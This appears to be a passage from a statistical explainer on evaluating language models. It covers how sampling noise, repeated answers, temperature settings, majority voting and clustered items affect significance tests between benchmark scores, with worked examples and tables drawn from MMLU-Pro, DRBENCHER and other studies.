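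With 10 answers per item, the standard error in the example is about 0.58 points on the benchmark's own items, compared with 1.08 points over the item population. A lead of 1.5 points is 2.6 standard errors on the benchmark's own items but only 1.4 over the item population. A is better on this benchmark, but the evidence that it would also be better on a new one is weak.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, describes the same pattern on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

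Some evaluators estimate prediction noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and calculating the standard deviation of the pass rates. This estimate leaves out data noise and is imprecise. Wang simulated five runs on 100 items and estimated the variance both from the five pass rates and from the spread of answers within each item. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second.

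### How much does averaging help?

Miller calculates that, for a single model in the evenly spread example, sampling two answers per item reduces the variance of the pass rate by a third, and that sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds. Averaging answers helps a paired comparison more because pairing has already removed some of the data noise. Two answers per item reduce the variance of the difference by 40%, ten reduce it by 72%, and the limit is 80%.

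Adding new items is better than sampling repeated answers if both take the same effort. Ten answers to each of 1,000 items give a standard error of 1.08 points, while one answer to each of 10,000 items gives 0.65 points. Repeated answers are useful mainly because evaluators usually can't add items to an existing benchmark.

Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, at least at the temperatures developers normally use. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging many answers to each problem could therefore reduce the total standard error by more than half, about as much as on HumanEval.

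The gain can be even larger for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired z was 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions saved during training) raised it to 3.5. Averaging five independent results can multiply z by at most √5, or about 2.2. Here z doubled, so nearly all the noise came from the answers. However, the averaged test compares two stretches of training, not two finished models.

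Averaging doesn't always help this much. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had four small open models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro items 10 times each. Llama 3 8B got 906 items wrong every time and 524 right every time, so its score varied on only the other 570. Prediction noise made up about a quarter of the score variance for each Llama model and about a tenth or less for the two Qwen models, compared with two thirds in the evenly spread example.

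Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 also differed greatly on particular items. Among the 652 items where Cacioli could look for a change, the probability of passing changed by an average of 67 percentage points. These figures imply that even unlimited answers per item would reduce the variance of the difference by at most about a fifth. An evaluator can check this in advance by running a few dozen items several times.

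The gain from repeated sampling can also depend on the task. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In one task, models answer questions about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question varied less on the table task, so repeated sampling should help more on the logic task. Keller and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability. This method can also give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

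### What single answers can't show

One answer per item is enough for a valid test of the difference between two pass rates, but it does not reliably show which items a new version of a model has started or stopped answering correctly. Cacioli compared the changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 using 10 sampled answers per item, and then using one answer per item at temperature zero.

| | Change in 10 answers | No reliable change in 10 answers |
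|---|---|---|
| Single answers differ | 246 items | 83 items |
| Single answers agree | 179 items | 1,489 items |

The single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). Of the 329 changes they did show, 83 (25%) were not reliable. Cacioli describes these 83 in the abstract as 25% of the unchanged items, but they make up about 5% of those items. Discordant items can therefore support a conclusion about the overall gap even when many of them individually reflect chance.

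### Lowering the temperature

Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to zero so that a model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this unless the model will run at that temperature in use, because it can turn prediction noise into data noise. Suppose the items in the evenly spread example are true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it passes every item with u above one half and fails the rest. The prediction noise disappears, but the variance of u rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

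A lower temperature can also change the pass rate, in which case the evaluator is measuring a different system. If u is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model passes two thirds of the items at normal temperature and three quarters at zero.

When the answer is a single token (a word or part of one), Miller recommends scoring the item by the probability the model gives to the correct token. This removes the prediction noise without repeated runs. The method doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote.

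### Majority votes

Another way to get one result per item is to count a model as right if most of its answers are right. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) did this in *DRBENCHER*, where six models answered each of 268 questions three times. The questions require a model to identify something from clues, find facts about it and do a calculation. Lee and colleagues then ran McNemar's test on the majority results for every pair of models.

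This avoids the pooling error, because each model has 268 results and not 804. But the test no longer concerns the average pass rate. If a model passes an item with probability u, it passes at least two of three attempts with probability:

3u² − 2u³

This is below u when u is less than one half and above u when u is more than one half. A vote turns a 30% chance into 22% and a 70% chance into 78%, so it tends to lower scores on a hard benchmark. Lee and colleagues report averages over the three runs as their main results, but their count of failures uses majority votes, which makes it possible to compare the two:

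| Model | Average of three runs | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.8% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Qwen3-30B by 0.6 points on average and by 1.9 points after voting. The p-value of 0.40 is for the 1.9-point gap, though readers will probably connect it with the 0.6-point gap. Neither gap is close to significant, but averaging and voting could lead to different conclusions for a result nearer the significance threshold.

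Comparing majority votes and comparing average pass rates can give different results even with unlimited data. Suppose A has a 40% chance of passing every item, while B always passes 40% of the items and always fails the rest. Their average pass rates are equal, but with a majority vote over three answers per item, A passes about 35% of the items and B still passes 40%. McNemar's test on the votes would detect that difference with enough items.

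Wang argues that the right measure depends on how people will use the model. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 90% chance, both approach 100% when each model's most common answer over many samples is used. A different measure is appropriate when software can check the answers, as with formal proofs. With enough attempts, a model with a 10% chance on every problem will eventually solve them all, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50%. For a user who asks once and takes the answer, the average is the right measure, and the paired test should use averages too.

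### Related items

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, called clusters. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may translate one problem into 10 languages. *DRBENCHER* can include up to three questions about the same person, company or place, although a filter removes questions with very similar wording.

Fifteen questions on one passage give less information than 15 unrelated ones. Miller measured the effect on the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores:

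| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Standard error if items are unrelated | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent number of unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

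These ratios are for one model's score. The ratio for the difference between two models could be smaller, because a passage that lowers both models' chances of answering correctly by the same amount doesn't affect the difference. Clusters matter in a paired comparison when one model's advantage varies from passage to passage, for instance because A handles sports reports better and B handles history better.

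If the ratio for a difference were 1.88, as it is for a single score on MGSM, a paired test that ignored the clusters would have a false-positive rate of 30%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the two-proportion z-test would have a rate of 14%, because ignoring the pairing would offset part of the error from ignoring the clusters. Switching from the z-test to McNemar's test would then raise the false-positive rate unless the evaluator also accounted for the clusters.

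### Clustered standard errors on paired differences

Miller's solution is to calculate a clustered standard error from the item-level differences:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each item, then subtract the average difference. This gives the item's deviation.
2. Add up the deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

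The ordinary paired standard error squares each question's deviation from the average lead, then adds the squares. A clustered standard error adds the deviations within each passage before squaring, so related deviations build up and unrelated ones can cancel. Suppose A's average lead is 0.03 and a passage has five questions. If A gets all five right and B gets all five wrong, each deviation is 0.97. Squaring first gives 4.7, while adding first gives 23.5. If only A is right on two questions, only B is right on two others and they tie on the fifth, squaring first gives 4.0 and adding first gives 0.02. When the questions on a passage are unrelated, these differences between the two methods balance out over many passages, and the two standard errors are about the same.

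For clusters of equal size, a simple formula gives the increase in variance, known as the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (items per cluster − 1) × correlation between differences in the same cluster

In the running example, A's lead of 3.0 points had a paired standard error of 1.45 points. Suppose the 1,000 items consist of 200 passages with five questions each, and the models' score differences on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, which raises the standard error to 1.94 points. The z value falls from 2.07 to 1.55 and the p-value rises to 0.12, so A's lead is no longer significant. If the correlation were 0.25, the design effect would be 2, and the two-proportion z-test's standard error of 2.04 points would happen to be about right.

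Adding new passages would improve precision more than adding questions to the same passages, which helps only up to a limit. If the correlation within passages is 0.2, even unlimited questions on 200 passages give no more precision than 1,000 unrelated items.

Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster. If every item has the same number of answers, the clustered standard error on all the answers equals the standard error from averaging each item's answers first. When a benchmark has both repeated answers and shared passages, the passage should be the cluster, because it contains all the related results. A bootstrap must then draw whole passages, and a permutation test must swap the models' scores on a whole passage together.

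Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters, even when the benchmark has thousands of items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered benchmarks with up to 100 items and found that the usual intervals for one model's pass rate contained the true value too rarely, even with clustered standard errors. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that let the pass rate vary between clusters contained the true value as often as they should.

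### How clustering changes the MMLU-Pro ranking

Kotawala tested how clustering MMLU-Pro's items by subject affected comparisons within the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the benchmark's ranking. The 14 subjects averaged 859 items each. The benchmark had too few items to compare four of the nine pairs with 80% power when the analysis ignored clustering, and too few for six pairs when it accounted for clustering.

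The last column below gives approximate p-values for the gaps, calculated by dividing each paired z by the square root of the design effect.

| Ranks | Correlation within subjects | Design effect | Items needed if unrelated | Items needed with clusters | Clustered p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 1,697 | 2,327 | below 0.000001 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.0003 | 1.0 | 778 | 778 | below 0.000001 |
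| 3 and 4 | 0.0002 | 1.2 | 34,092 | 40,660 | 0.13 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 | 0.009 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 | 0.12 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 2.7 million | 31 million | 0.96 |
| 7 and 8 | −0.0002 | 1.0 | 4,628 | 4,628 | 0.000006 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.0010 | 1.9 | 13,086 | 24,632 | 0.05 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.0029 | 3.5 | 314,370 | 1.1 million | 0.77 |

The correlations are small, but the clusters are so large that a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. The two pairs that become unresolved with clustering are the fourth and fifth models and the fifth and sixth. The fourth model's 6.61-point lead is 14.6 standard errors if clustering is ignored and 2.6 if it is included. Kotawala attributes the large design effects to gaps between models that come mostly from particular subjects.

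The fourth model's lead is still significant, though the benchmark is now slightly too small for 80% power. The fifth model's lead over the sixth is no longer significant, and the eighth model's lead over the ninth is at the cut-off. Clustering has little effect on the pairs with the most similar results, such as the closely related models at the top.

Kotawala calls this a sensitivity analysis because it has only 14 clusters. With so few, the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is also too lenient, and one based on the t-distribution would be about 2.16. Kotawala checked the count of unresolved pairs in several ways:

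- Drawing 14 subjects at random, with repeats allowed, gave six unresolved pairs in 55% of 1,000 draws and five in 45%.
- Leaving out one subject at a time gave six unresolved pairs for 11 of the subjects and five for the other three (health, law and psychology).
- Splitting each subject into two clusters gave five unresolved pairs.
- Grouping items into four levels of difficulty gave nine.
- Assigning items to 14 clusters at random gave four, the same as without clustering.

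The first two checks suggest no single subject causes the result. The results for half-subjects and difficulty levels are less informative. Two halves of one subject are still related, so treating them as separate clusters probably understates the uncertainty. Kotawala defined the difficulty levels by how often the ten ranked models passed each item, so these clusters depend on the results the test compares.

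Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the population the items are drawn from. A new reading test would have new passages, so passages are part of the random draw. But a new version of MMLU-Pro might well keep the same 14 subjects and change only the questions. A's strength in law and weakness in physics would then carry over, so the differences between subjects would not add chance error. The ordinary paired test would be appropriate, or even slightly conservative.

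The clustered result is more relevant to someone who wants to apply the ranking to subjects outside the benchmark. Models' strengths vary by subject. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. The paired results for a single subject are therefore more useful to a buyer who needs a model for that subject, though they are less precise because they cover fewer items.
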